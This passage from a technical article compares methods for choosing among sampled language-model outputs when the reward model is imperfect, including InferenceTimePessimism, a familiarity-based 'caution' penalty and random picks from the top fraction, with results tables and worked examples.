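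Let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the original generator's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any selection rule falls short of the target's average quality by at least √C·ε/4. Best-of-n can fall short by much more than this, even with the best choice of n. Its worst-case loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3) as ε shrinks, because drawing enough samples to include good outputs also brings in more overrated ones. Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.001, the worst-case loss is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible rule.

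Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the better rate in four steps:

1. Draw n outputs and score them.
2. Give each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The developer chooses β, and the algorithm finds the cutoff λ that makes the average weight 1.
3. Draw outputs again, one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted output, or the final draw if none is accepted.

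Suppose the first step produces scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.33, and outputs with these scores have relative selection chances of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Halving β makes the rule greedier, and the chances become 0%, 0%, 25% and 75%.

These weights grow in proportion to the score above the cutoff, whereas a KL penalty makes them grow exponentially. They exactly solve an optimization problem that rewards high scores but penalizes the average squared reweighting factor, the same quantity that limited the worst-case overstatement earlier. With β set to about ε/√C, the loss is at most a constant times √C·ε. For any fixed β, drawing more candidates can't push quality below a guaranteed level. Developers rarely know C or ε, so they have to tune β.

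The table shows how much more accurate this algorithm was than best-of-n, using Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates. Each figure is the algorithm's percentage improvement over the generator's ordinary answers minus best-of-n's improvement.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +6.5 | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +1.5 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-RM | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Armo-RM | −0.7 | +4.9 | +5.0 |

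Only the gain with OASST on GSM8K is far outside the margins of error, and in that case best-of-n did worse than no selection. The comparison also favors the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, criticizes this approach as too conservative because a limit on reweighting applies to all rare outputs, including those the evaluator scores correctly. The paper instead estimates how unfamiliar each output is to the reward model.

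The method, called caution, trains a small predictor network on the generator's ordinary answers to reproduce the values in one of the reward model's internal layers. The predictor tends to be less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no graded answers.

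The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts and tested it on three sets of problems. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B, and the reward model was OASST. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512 candidates.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
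| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The cautious rule removed most of the decline in accuracy on GSM8K and raised peak accuracy. But choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model beat choosing by reward alone on all three tests. On the two harder tests, it also beat combining familiarity with reward. The reward model was therefore poor at picking answers to these problems, and much of the benefit of caution came from relying on it less.

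Some of the gain may also come from recognizing the expected format. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line. The more cautious rule ranked it 996th. A task in which the best answers look unusual would be a harder test of that rule.

Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network removed most of the benefit. The strength of the penalty mattered less, and results were similar over a moderate range of strengths.

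### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Block co-wrote the proof that best-of-n can be suboptimal and a later paper that limits the importance of that result. The later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), measures success by *win rate*, the probability that the selected output is better than a random output from the original generator, with ties counting as half. It measures error by how often the evaluator ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Both measures, like best-of-n itself, depend only on the order of outputs. Multiplying every score by ten would therefore leave both unchanged, although it would change a root-mean-square error.

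Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of failure. A disastrous output can greatly lower average quality, but in a comparison it counts as a single loss, however bad it is.

In the earlier example with one disastrous output in 1,000, selecting from about 350 candidates gives average quality no better than that of a random pick, yet the selected output would still beat a random one about 67% of the time. This is because the selected output is disastrous in 30% of cases and usually very good in the rest. Win rate is a reasonable measure if users choose between two chatbots' answers, but average quality is better if one terrible answer can do more harm than several good ones can offset.

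If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and Huang and colleagues also find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. All the tasks in their table have right-or-wrong answers, and they suggest this is why their algorithm had only a small advantage.

Sriraman and Block agree that too many candidates can still lower the win rate. They propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates by score, where the developer chooses M. With 1,000 candidates and M = 20, for example, the rule picks one of the top 50. No output can become more than about 20 times as likely as it was without selection, however many candidates the system draws. They prove that this rule achieves the best possible rate for win rate, without a decline when the number of candidates is large. They also prove that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can do arbitrarily worse by that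 measure.

In the example with the rare disaster, picking from the top 5% of 1,000 candidates gives an average quality of about 1.3, while best-of-n gives −2.32. Without the disastrous outputs, the same rule gives 1.46 and best-of-n gives 2.29. The more cautious rule therefore gives up about a third of the true gain when the evaluator's highest scores are reliable.

### Which errors each method can handle

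The table compares the methods, including what happens when an evaluator gives a bad output a confidently high score.

| Method | Assumption about errors | Cost in true gain | Effect on a confident mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average several evaluators | Their errors differ | None if all are equally accurate | Helps if few of them share it |
| Lowest score or disagreement penalty | Overrated outputs cause disagreement | Rejects good outputs that one evaluator underrates | Helps if at least one evaluator doesn't share it |
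| Smaller n | Mistakes are rare and score highly | Loses the benefit of a larger search | Helps if it is rare |
| Soft best-of-n with HedgeTune | Graded outputs resemble future ones | Small if the graded sample is good | Helps if it appears in the graded sample |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Average error on ordinary outputs is small | Limits the benefit of very high scores | Helps if it is rare |
| Caution | Mistakes occur on unfamiliar outputs | Rejects good but unusual outputs | Helps if the output looks unfamiliar |
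| Random pick from the top 1/M | Ordinary pairs are mostly in the right order | About a third in the example above | Helps if it is much rarer than 1 in M |

Most of these methods fail if a mistake is common and the evaluators confidently score it highly. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers to a prompt contain the same mistake, and every evaluator scores them above all the others. A random pick would be mistaken 30% of the time, but best-of-16 returns a mistaken answer 99.7% of the time. Picking from the top 5% of a large set always returns one, because mistaken answers fill the top 5%. Averaging doesn't help because the evaluators agree, and caution about unfamiliar answers doesn't help because the mistake is familiar.

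A held-out check of 20 correctly graded answers would almost certainly include a mistake this common. Developers can then use those grades to tune the selection rule, or change how the evaluator works, for example by making a judge solve the problem first. The same check would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, but picking from the top 5% would return that mistake only about 2% of the time.
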